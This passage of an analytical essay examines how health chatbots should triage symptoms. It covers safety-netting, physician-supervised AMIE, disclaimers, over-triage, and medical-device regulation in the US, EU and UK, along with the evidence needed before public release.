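A short differential is a list of two or three conditions, with the dangerous one identified and an explanation of what would tell them apart. It is meant to help people like the Oxford participants, who struggled to pick the right condition from a chatbot's suggestions. But shortening the list can leave out the right diagnosis, which was missing from AMIE's top three suggestions in the clinic more often than from its full list.

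Cautious wording doesn't seem to convey uncertainty well. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, showed 115 people 15 chatbot replies about common health problems. Participants generally thought the chatbot sounded confident, even when its wording was tentative. For example, 36% agreed that it was accurate to describe a headache with disturbed vision as "probably just eye strain or dehydration". The researchers classed this advice as inaccurate, without a clinician's review. They suggest showing uncertainty explicitly, such as with probability ranges. These would help only if the probabilities were well calibrated.

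The advice should also include one main instruction on where to go and how soon. Advice can sound urgent without including one. In *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage*, a 2026 test with Japanese vignettes, a model repeatedly failed to make urgent action its main instruction when there were red-flag symptoms. The researchers point out that an evaluation based on fluency or general warnings could easily miss this. A single instruction leaves less room for exceptions, such as when some models told a patient with diabetes to check their ketones first. Nobody seems to have tested whether people follow a single instruction more often than a conditional plan.

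Safety-netting means telling the person which changes to watch for, and when and where to return if they occur. It protects against a missed diagnosis as well as an illness that is still developing. Doctors don't always do it fully. *Safety-netting communication during telephone consultations*, a study of recorded calls with general practitioners, found that the doctor gave no timeframe in 12 of the 36 instances of telling a patient what to do if the problem persisted. Written advice appeared in only 4 of the 58 consultations with any safety-netting. A chatbot's advice is already in writing, so the patient can reread it.

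Sutaria and colleagues found that when a symptom checker got the diagnosis right, it usually linked to further reading that described red flags. These links don't help patients who get the wrong diagnosis, and they need the warning most. Warnings should therefore fit the symptom and cover dangerous conditions that the chatbot ranks as unlikely.

Designers may be tempted to cut safety-netting because it makes replies longer. In Xiao and colleagues' test of lung questions, Grok 4.1 gave the shortest and most readable answers, but it less often included safety-netting or recognized all the warning signs. The study doesn't show that brevity caused the omissions. A short reply could still include the two or three symptom changes that matter most.

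### Leaving the advice to a doctor

The simplest handover is a summary that the patient can read to a clinician. In the four-case experiment, the models produced such a summary in 10 of 12 conversations when instructed to, and in none otherwise. Nobody rated whether the summaries were complete or useful.

In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) built a version of AMIE that takes the history but gives no individual diagnosis or treatment advice. A doctor reviews the case afterwards and decides what to tell the patient, so nobody has to watch the conversation live.

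The interview resembles AMIE's in the Boston clinic. AMIE takes a general history, asks questions to test a draft differential and gives the patient a summary to confirm. A separate program checks every reply for individual advice before the patient sees it, and can rewrite it up to three times. When one patient asked about cancer, AMIE answered that it couldn't discuss specific possibilities yet. Another program then writes a clinical note and a draft message to the patient. The supervising doctor can edit both and either approve the message or ask for a follow-up consultation.

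The researchers tested AMIE with actors in 60 scenarios. Each actor played the same scenario three times: with AMIE, with a less experienced primary care doctor, and with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Like AMIE, the clinicians were not allowed to give advice. More experienced doctors then reviewed the cases without knowing who had taken the history, and an independent group of doctors judged the results.

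| Measure | AMIE | Primary care doctors | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individual advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| Right diagnosis listed first | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Supervising doctor approved the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Favourable rating for overall quality after review | 68.3% | 35.0% | 43.3% |

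AMIE also asked about 64% of the red flags listed for each scenario, while the two groups of clinicians asked about 40% and 52%. The lists were deliberately broad, and even a very good clinician wouldn't cover everything on them.

The comparison probably underestimates the clinicians, as Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge, because they had no training in this way of working and primary care doctors are used to giving advice as they go. A language model also scored the diagnoses. The results are still good evidence that a chatbot can take a useful history without giving a diagnosis.

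The results are less reassuring about the doctor's review. The supervising doctors' edits improved the quality of AMIE's differential diagnosis in only 6.7% of scenarios and reduced it in 21.7%. The independent doctors judged the final decision appropriate in half of AMIE's cases. Reviewers did correct made-up or missing facts in AMIE's output. In one such error, AMIE missed pain in the upper right abdomen and therefore rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely.

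Reviewing a case took doctors about 40% less time than a full text consultation had taken in the earlier AMIE study. But AMIE's notes were long and took a lot of effort to review. Live supervision requires more work from doctors. Vedadi and colleagues describe Mo, a chatbot on the telehealth platform Alan. A general practitioner must rate each of Mo's replies within 15 minutes.

A delayed review is unsuitable for emergencies. The researchers' definition of individual advice includes referrals, so a strict version of the review would stop the chatbot from telling someone with a possible brain bleed to go to hospital. A public service would need an exception for red flags and a way to make sure that someone reads the handover. In 16 of the 60 surveys returned by clinicians at the Boston clinic, the clinician reported not having had a chance to look at AMIE's transcript or summary before the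 appointment.

### Why a general disclaimer does little

Many chatbots add a disclaimer that they are not a doctor or can make mistakes, but users can't tell from it whether a particular answer is risky. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* (2025) found almost no linear relationship between how often DeepSeek R1 included a disclaimer and how often its answers were potentially harmful.

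The evidence on how people react to disclaimers is weak. In Denecke and Gabarron's survey, the share of participants who would seek a second opinion ranged from 50 to 89% for replies with a disclaimer and from 41 to 88% for those without. The replies also differed in accuracy and subject, so the survey can't isolate the disclaimer's effect. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) found that a disclaimer's position had no significant effect among 52 people, some of whom took the warning as a sign of honesty.

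However, *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (2026) cites a study in which people who heard a disclaimer were more likely to contact a health professional, so disclaimers may help in some circumstances. But unlike "this is not medical advice", a warning such as "go to an emergency department if you faint" gives the person something to do. Denecke and Gabarron also recommend warnings that fit the symptom.

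### A headache conversation, rewritten

Suppose a person types "my head really hurts". In a poor conversation, the chatbot lists migraine, tension headache and dehydration as possible causes, recommends a painkiller and a dark room, and says it isn't a doctor. The person takes the painkiller and goes to bed.

In the rewritten version, the same person says that the pain "came out of nowhere" and can't say how quickly it peaked. They are 50 and get migraines, but this headache is different and much more intense. They have no other symptoms and plan to sleep it off. These are the chatbot's lines, in order:

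| What the chatbot writes | What the line does |
|---|---|
| "Have you fainted, had a seizure, or become weak or confused? If so, call an ambulance now. If not, is your neck stiff, and how quickly did the pain reach its worst?" | Asks about red flags first and protects someone who stops reading here |
| "By 'out of nowhere', do you mean it peaked within about five minutes, or that nothing set it off?" | Asks back about a vague answer |
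| "How old are you? Do you have any illnesses or take any medicines? Have you had a headache like this before?" | Obtains the minimum history |
| "You're 50 and get migraines, but this one is different and much worse. It began suddenly, and we don't know how fast it peaked. Is anything wrong or missing?" | Lets the user correct the facts, and still names no cause |
| "Go to an emergency department now. Don't sleep it off or wait to see if a painkiller works." | Gives one instruction and corrects an unsafe plan |
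| "It could be a migraine, but I can't rule out a bleed around the brain. That needs a hospital assessment." | Gives a short differential and shows the uncertainty |
| "Call an ambulance if you faint, have a seizure, or become weak or confused on the way." | Provides safety-netting |
| "Show this to the staff: sudden severe headache today, unlike usual migraines, time to peak unknown, no fainting or stiff neck." | Hands the facts over to a clinician |

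The chatbot gives its main advice only after four messages, but a "yes" to the first question would have ended the interview at once. If the person had instead said that the pain built up over two hours and felt like all their other migraines, the same questions would have supported staying at home, with advice on when to seek help. The example is invented, and its wording would need testing with users.

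### Does caution send too many people to hospital?

Most headaches are harmless, and a chatbot that refers every doubtful case could fill emergency departments with people who don't need to be there. The longer waits could harm patients with real emergencies. This concern is reasonable because language models already tend to recommend more care than necessary.

Kopka and Feufel (2026), in *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice*, tried to reduce this tendency with prompts modelled on how people decide under uncertainty. The first prompt, based on the theory of recognition-primed decision-making, told the model to look for a familiar type of case, consider the usual decision and imagine carrying it out. The second followed data-frame theory, in which people form an interpretation, look for facts that don't fit it and revise it if necessary. The researchers gave ten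 OpenAI models 45 real messages from an online "ask the doctor" service and ran each combination ten times.

| Care needed | Cases | Plain prompt | Recognition prompt | Data-frame prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 2 | 100% | 99% | 98% |
| Non-emergency | 30 | 82.5% | 82.0% | 82.8% |
| Self-care | 13 | 13.4% | 29.8% | 24.6% |
| All | 45 | 63.3% | 67.6% | 66.7% |

(The emergency figures come from the paper's results for each model; its text swaps the two new prompts.) All of the improvement came from telling more people that they could look after themselves, but 88% of all errors were still over-triage.

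The study included only two emergencies, far too few to show that the prompts are safe. GPT-4.1 recommended too little care in 4 of its 20 emergency runs with the data-frame prompt, but made no such errors with the plain prompt. Neither prompt clearly helped GPT-5.2, which almost never recommended self-care. The models also couldn't ask questions, so the study tested only how they judged a fixed message.

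Good questions can reduce needless referrals as well as missed emergencies, which is the best reply to the objection. In the earlier cost example, asking one good question first cost far less than referring everyone. A system can also send doubtful cases to a clinician instead of an emergency department, but that moves much of the work to the clinician.

In *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested safety tools, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 2,000 real text messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes. Doctors found a hazard in 8.2% of the messages. No tool or combination of tools was accurate enough to work without a clinician. The single tool with the best balance between catching hazards and avoiding false alarms caught only 59% of the hazards and wrongly flagged 41%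 of the other messages.

Two arrangements with clinician review met the researchers' safety target. Per 1,000 messages, the first flagged 729 and missed 12 of about 83 hazards, while the second flagged 878 and missed 5. Only about one in ten or eleven flagged messages was a real hazard, and clinicians did not have to review just 27% of messages under the first arrangement and 12% under the second. But the tools had to judge each message without asking follow-up questions, and one or two questions might have shown that many of the flagged messages were harmless.

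## What must be shown before the public relies on such a system?

The tools that Basu and colleagues tested still needed a clinician's oversight, but people use chatbots at home without it. Whether a company must prove anything before releasing such a product depends largely on whether the law treats it as a medical device. That often depends more on the company's stated purpose for the product than on how people use it.

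### When is it a medical device?

| | Checker that suggests likely conditions | General chatbot with no medical claims |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A device, but the regulator leaves simple ones alone | Disputed |
| European Union | A device, normally class IIa or higher | Not normally a device |
| United Kingdom | Usually a device, class I or IIa | Unlikely to be a device |

US law defines a device partly by its purpose, which includes diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The 21st Century Cures Act exempts some software that supports medical decisions. According to FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, exempt software has to meet four conditions:

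- It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
- It displays or analyses medical information.
- It gives its recommendations to a health professional.
- It lets the professional check the basis for a recommendation instead of relying mainly on the software.

The third condition excludes software for patients, and the FDA says such software meets the definition of a device. Software that lists possible causes of a headache can therefore be exempt if it is for a doctor who has time to check the list, but not if it is for the patient.

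Even if a symptom checker is legally a medical device, regulators may not check it. The FDA publishes a list of software for which it doesn't intend to enforce its requirements because it considers the risk to the public lower. The list includes programs that use a checklist of common symptoms to suggest conditions, and questionnaires that recommend a type of health care facility. Many traditional symptom checkers fit these descriptions. It is less clear whether they cover a chatbot that generates its own questions, and the only dated entry on the list is from 2016. The lower-risk label is also debatable, because such software can recommend that someone with a brain bleed stay at home.

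The EU's written rules are stricter. Rule 11 of its Medical Device Regulation, as quoted by the consultancy Johner Institute, puts software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment in class IIa. The software moves to class IIb if those decisions could cause serious deterioration or surgery, and to class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. Manufacturers can generally certify class I products themselves, but an outside body has to assess products in higher classes. Read literally, the rule would put any checker that could miss a brain bleed in class III. In practice, such checkers aren't automatically placed in that class. Ada, for example, has class IIa certification.

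The EU's AI Act will add duties such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight for high-risk systems. An amendment in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, which include triage of emergency patients. For AI in products that already need outside certification, such as many medical devices, the duties apply from 2 August 2028.

The UK regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), covers these tools in *Symptom checkers*, an appendix to its software guidance. A checker that picks out the conditions matching a user's symptoms may be a medical device. One that lists every match in alphabetical order probably isn't, and neither is one that only tells the user to see a GP or go to hospital. That last exclusion is odd from a safety point of view, since bad advice about where to go can do harm even without a diagnosis.

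Checkers that do count as devices are in class I unless they "allow direct diagnosis", which moves them to class IIa. For software used by the public, suggesting a diagnosis may be enough to put it in the higher class. The UK rules are changing, and Patient Safety Learning (2026) summarises a Health Service Journal report on concerns about the draft. One concern was that a chatbot for treating severe mental health problems could fall in the same category as a walking stick, and the company behind it could certify it itself.

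### Does "not for diagnosis" settle it?

OpenAI says ChatGPT Health helps people understand test results and prepare for appointments, and is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". In the Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026), Quincy Martin and Alex Peile argue that this disclaimer doesn't exempt the product from medical device law. The FDA can infer a product's intended use from any relevant source, including its design and what the company knows about its customers. OpenAI knows that people ask about symptoms, so Martin and Peile reason that diagnosis is part of the intended use unless the company builds in restrictions to stop them.

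They have good grounds for saying that a disclaimer alone can't decide whether ChatGPT Health is a medical device. Their claim that foreseeing a use amounts to intending it is weaker, because it might make a search engine a medical device too. Their best reply is that ChatGPT Health tailors its answers to a user's own medical records, which makes the answers look like medical judgements about that person. But even if they are right about the definition, the FDA could choose not to enforce its rules, as it does for simple symptom checkers.

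Generative AI had largely escaped FDA oversight by the time ChatGPT Health launched, according to *OpenAI’s GPT Health nudges AI closer to FDA regulatory divide* (McCarty, 2026). In August, the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. Its framework rates a device by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do, according to *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026). A chatbot that advises people at home would presumably rate high on both, since no clinician sees the advice and a missed emergency can be fatal.

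The paper asks for views but sets no rules, and it drew hundreds of comments (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*). Groups representing health care providers want developers to be responsible for safety and performance (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). But the companies' terms of use currently limit their liability to $100 for OpenAI and Anthropic and $500 for Google (The Medical Republic, *Who’s accountable when your AI health assistant gets it wrong?*).

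According to the MHRA's *Large Language Models and software as a medical device* (2023), a general-purpose model whose developer makes no medical claims is unlikely to be a medical device, but one adapted for or directed towards medical purposes probably is. Pye's *ChatGPT Health likely to be regulated as 'medical device' in the UK* (2026) reports that OpenAI had not released ChatGPT Health in the UK or EU by mid-January 2026 because of the extra compliance work. Someone in London could still type "my head really hurts" into ordinary ChatGPT, so the rules had held back only the version designed for health questions.

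The MHRA is also sceptical of disclaimers. Its 2026 guidance on software that writes up consultations treats them as ineffective if they contradict a product's other claims, according to the law firm Bristows' *New MHRA guidance on regulation of ambient voice technology*. Delegates at a workshop the agency held in February 2026 went further and thought that a product's status should depend on what it actually does and the risks it poses. Their views, recorded in the MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop*, aren't official policy.

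Even these delegates were less worried by a chatbot that writes "You may have this disease" than by one that writes "You have this disease". That distinction is hard to reconcile with the MHRA's appendix, under which an indicative diagnosis may be enough for class IIa. It is also a poor guide to safety, because "You may have a migraine" can lead a person with a brain bleed to stay at home just as easily as "You have a migraine".

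The delegates also recognised that if certified products refuse many questions, users may turn to general chatbots that answer everything. They therefore recommended that unregulated models stop giving medical advice. This would prevent some false reassurance, but a complete ban would also stop a chatbot from telling someone to call an ambulance.

### Five stages of evidence

Device status determines who has to produce evidence, but it doesn't settle what evidence would be enough. Existing research suggests a sequence of five stages, starting with the cheapest and safest:

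| Stage | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Complete written cases | Whether the system can interpret the facts | Whether it would obtain them |
| Simulated patients | Whether it asks useful questions, over thousands of conversations | How real people describe symptoms or understand advice |
| Laypeople with scenarios | Whether users choose better care than a control group | What people notice and do when they are ill |
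| Supervised use by real patients | Whether it copes with real symptoms, and what clinicians have to correct | Rare errors, or what happens without supervision |
| Monitoring after release | Rare harms, and the effects of updates | What users would have done otherwise, unless there is a comparison group |

A system that fails an early stage probably isn't ready for the next, but passing is only weak evidence that it will do well later. The models in the Oxford study did well on complete cases but gave their users little help, so Bean and colleagues called for testing with real users. AMIE has reached supervised use, but nobody has published a test of whether its users choose the right care on their own.

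Two American doctors who reviewed the Oxford trial and the ChatGPT Health triage study drew similar lessons. Kenny Lin, a family physician, wants chatbots to get much better at asking for facts that patients don't know are relevant (*Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*). Sumant Ranji of the University of California, San Francisco, considers real-world triage the decisive test, and for now he advises patients not to use public chatbots for diagnosis or triage (*Analyzing New Research on LLMs and Patient Triage*). That is a reasonable precaution, but neither study followed people who were ill, so neither could show that patients who take his advice fare better.

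Small clinical studies can't establish that a system is safe. No doctor had to stop any of AMIE's 100 conversations in the Boston clinic. If a proportion p of conversations needed stopping, the chance of seeing none in 100 would be:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰

This probability is still about 5% when p is 3%. So even among patients like those in the study, the result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, or 30,000 conversations in a million.

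Missed emergencies are harder still to measure because emergencies are rare. Suppose a system misses 8% of them and researchers want to know that figure to within five percentage points. The number of emergencies they need is:

n = 1.96² × 0.08 × 0.92 / 0.05² ≈ 113

If 1% of users have an emergency, the study needs about 11,300 users, and researchers have to find out what was wrong with each of them. (The 1% and 8% are illustrative.) Researchers could recruit patients in emergency departments instead, but those patients have already decided to seek care.

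Two reporting guidelines make such studies easier to judge. One is CHART, the Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool from 2025, which covers studies of chatbots that give health advice. Researchers who follow it report the model and version, their prompts, how they questioned the chatbot and how they judged its answers. These details can change the result, as the replications of the ChatGPT Health study showed.

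DECIDE-AI (2022) is a guideline for reporting the first small-scale use of AI decision support in real care, before a large trial. Researchers who follow it report details such as how people used the system, what errors occurred and whether the developers changed it during the study. It is mainly meant for clinicians' tools, so a study of a chatbot for patients would also need to report what the patients understood and did. Neither guideline sets a level of performance that a system must reach, so researchers could follow both fully and still be describing a dangerous chatbot.

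### Looking for harm after release

According to the MHRA, UK manufacturers of medical devices have had to plan since June 2025 how they will monitor their products and investigate, report, and fix serious problems. These duties apply only to medical devices, so they probably don't cover the general chatbots that most people use.

Complaints wouldn't reveal much about false reassurance, because harm at home can easily go unreported. The workshop's delegates suggested that clinicians could act as "smoke detectors". Hospitals could, for instance, ask everyone with a newly diagnosed bleed whether they had consulted a chatbot first and what it advised. This would find cases that companies can't see in their own logs, but it would still miss people who died at home. It could give a chatbot's miss rate only if the answers covered nearly all of that chatbot's users who had a bleed.

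The MHRA's *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report* warns that people tend to check a system less carefully once it has been consistently accurate. A doctor who has approved 500 sensible messages may read the next one less closely, so a supervised trial lasting a few weeks could overestimate how much protection the doctor provides after a year.

### Can a regulator approve a model that keeps changing?

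Developers have already replaced the models in the Oxford trial and in SymptomAI. If every new model needed a full trial, patients could be left with an older, less accurate one while the new one waited for approval. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns that a badly calibrated framework could delay access to useful tools. In September 2026, Britain's National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare found that existing approaches largely suit products that stay the same and don't easily allow the regular updates that AI needs, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*.

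However, frequent change is also a reason for more checking. The MHRA found that the behaviour of products based on language models can shift significantly because of the model alone. An update that makes replies shorter and friendlier might also remove a question about how fast a headache came on. Without a check before release, patients would be the first to discover the omission.

One compromise is for the regulator to approve a plan for changes in advance. The company specifies which changes it may make, how it will test them and which results would block a release. MHRA's *Advancing AI regulation in healthcare* (2026) recommends clear guidance on such plans. *Exploring the future of Medical Device regulation with the MHRA’s AI Airlock* (Templeman-Coleman, 2026) describes an NHS England team trying out new regulatory ideas on a language-model tool.

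Tests of an updated chatbot need enough cases to detect a decline. If an update raised the share of missed emergencies from 8% to 12%, a company would need nearly 900 emergency cases per version for an 80% chance of detecting the rise with a standard statistical test. It would need fewer if both versions answered the same cases. A test with 50 emergencies, the number in Xiao and colleagues' study, would usually miss the rise. The company could detect such a decline cheaply with written cases, but it would need a new test with people if it changed how the chatbot asks questions or presents its advice.

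The commission also proposes staged authorisation, which MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares to L-plates for learner drivers. New models would start under close supervision and gain fuller authorisation as evidence accumulated. This seems to suit chatbots better than a single approval or none, provided the regulator can also withdraw authorisation. The commission wants stronger enforcement powers, including fines, but the government has yet to respond. The commission's scheme wouldn't cover general chatbots that don't meet the definition of a medical device.

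### Better than what?

A chatbot can be worse than a doctor and still help someone who would otherwise have no advice at all. Supporters of light regulation stress this point. Reason's *The FDA's Hands-Off Approach to Medical AI Is a Win* (2026) emphasises cost, access and consumer choice, and gives the example of an AI service in Utah that refills prescriptions for $4. (Refilling a prescription is a narrower task than working out why someone's head hurts.)

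The case for comparing chatbots with doctors is that they increasingly do a doctor's work, and people may use them in place of one. Being better than nothing is a low standard for a product that draws patients away from good care. Martin and Peile add that disadvantaged users are more likely to elicit errors from chatbots and have a strong financial reason to believe false reassurance. The people with the least access to a doctor could therefore also get the worst advice.

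A web search is the most realistic alternative for many people, and it is roughly what the Oxford control group used. By that standard, the 2024 chatbots hadn't shown a benefit. But people differ in what they would do without a chatbot, and this can reverse the result. Suppose that, in an emergency, 90% of people who call a doctor or nurse get to hospital in time, along with 60% of those who search the web and 20% of those who do nothing. A chatbot gets 75% of its users there. (All of these numbers are illustrative.)

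| What people would otherwise do | Good access to care | Poor access to care |
|---|---|---|
| Call a doctor or nurse | 70% | 10% |
| Search the web | 25% | 50% |
| Do nothing | 5% | 40% |
| Reach hospital in time without the chatbot | 79% | 47% |
| Reach hospital in time with it | 75% | 75% |

The same chatbot slightly harms the first group and greatly helps the second. If Martin and Peile are right about errors and the chatbot gets only 55% of the second group to hospital, its benefit to that group falls from 28 percentage points to 8.

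The fairest comparison is with what the intended users would have done without the system, which a trial can measure by randomly assigning some people to carry on as usual. A company that wants to replace a nurse helpline should have to show that its system performs as well as the nurses. A free app for people without a doctor could reasonably be held to a lower standard, but that standard should still rule out reassuring someone who has just described a sudden, severe headache and a stiff neck.
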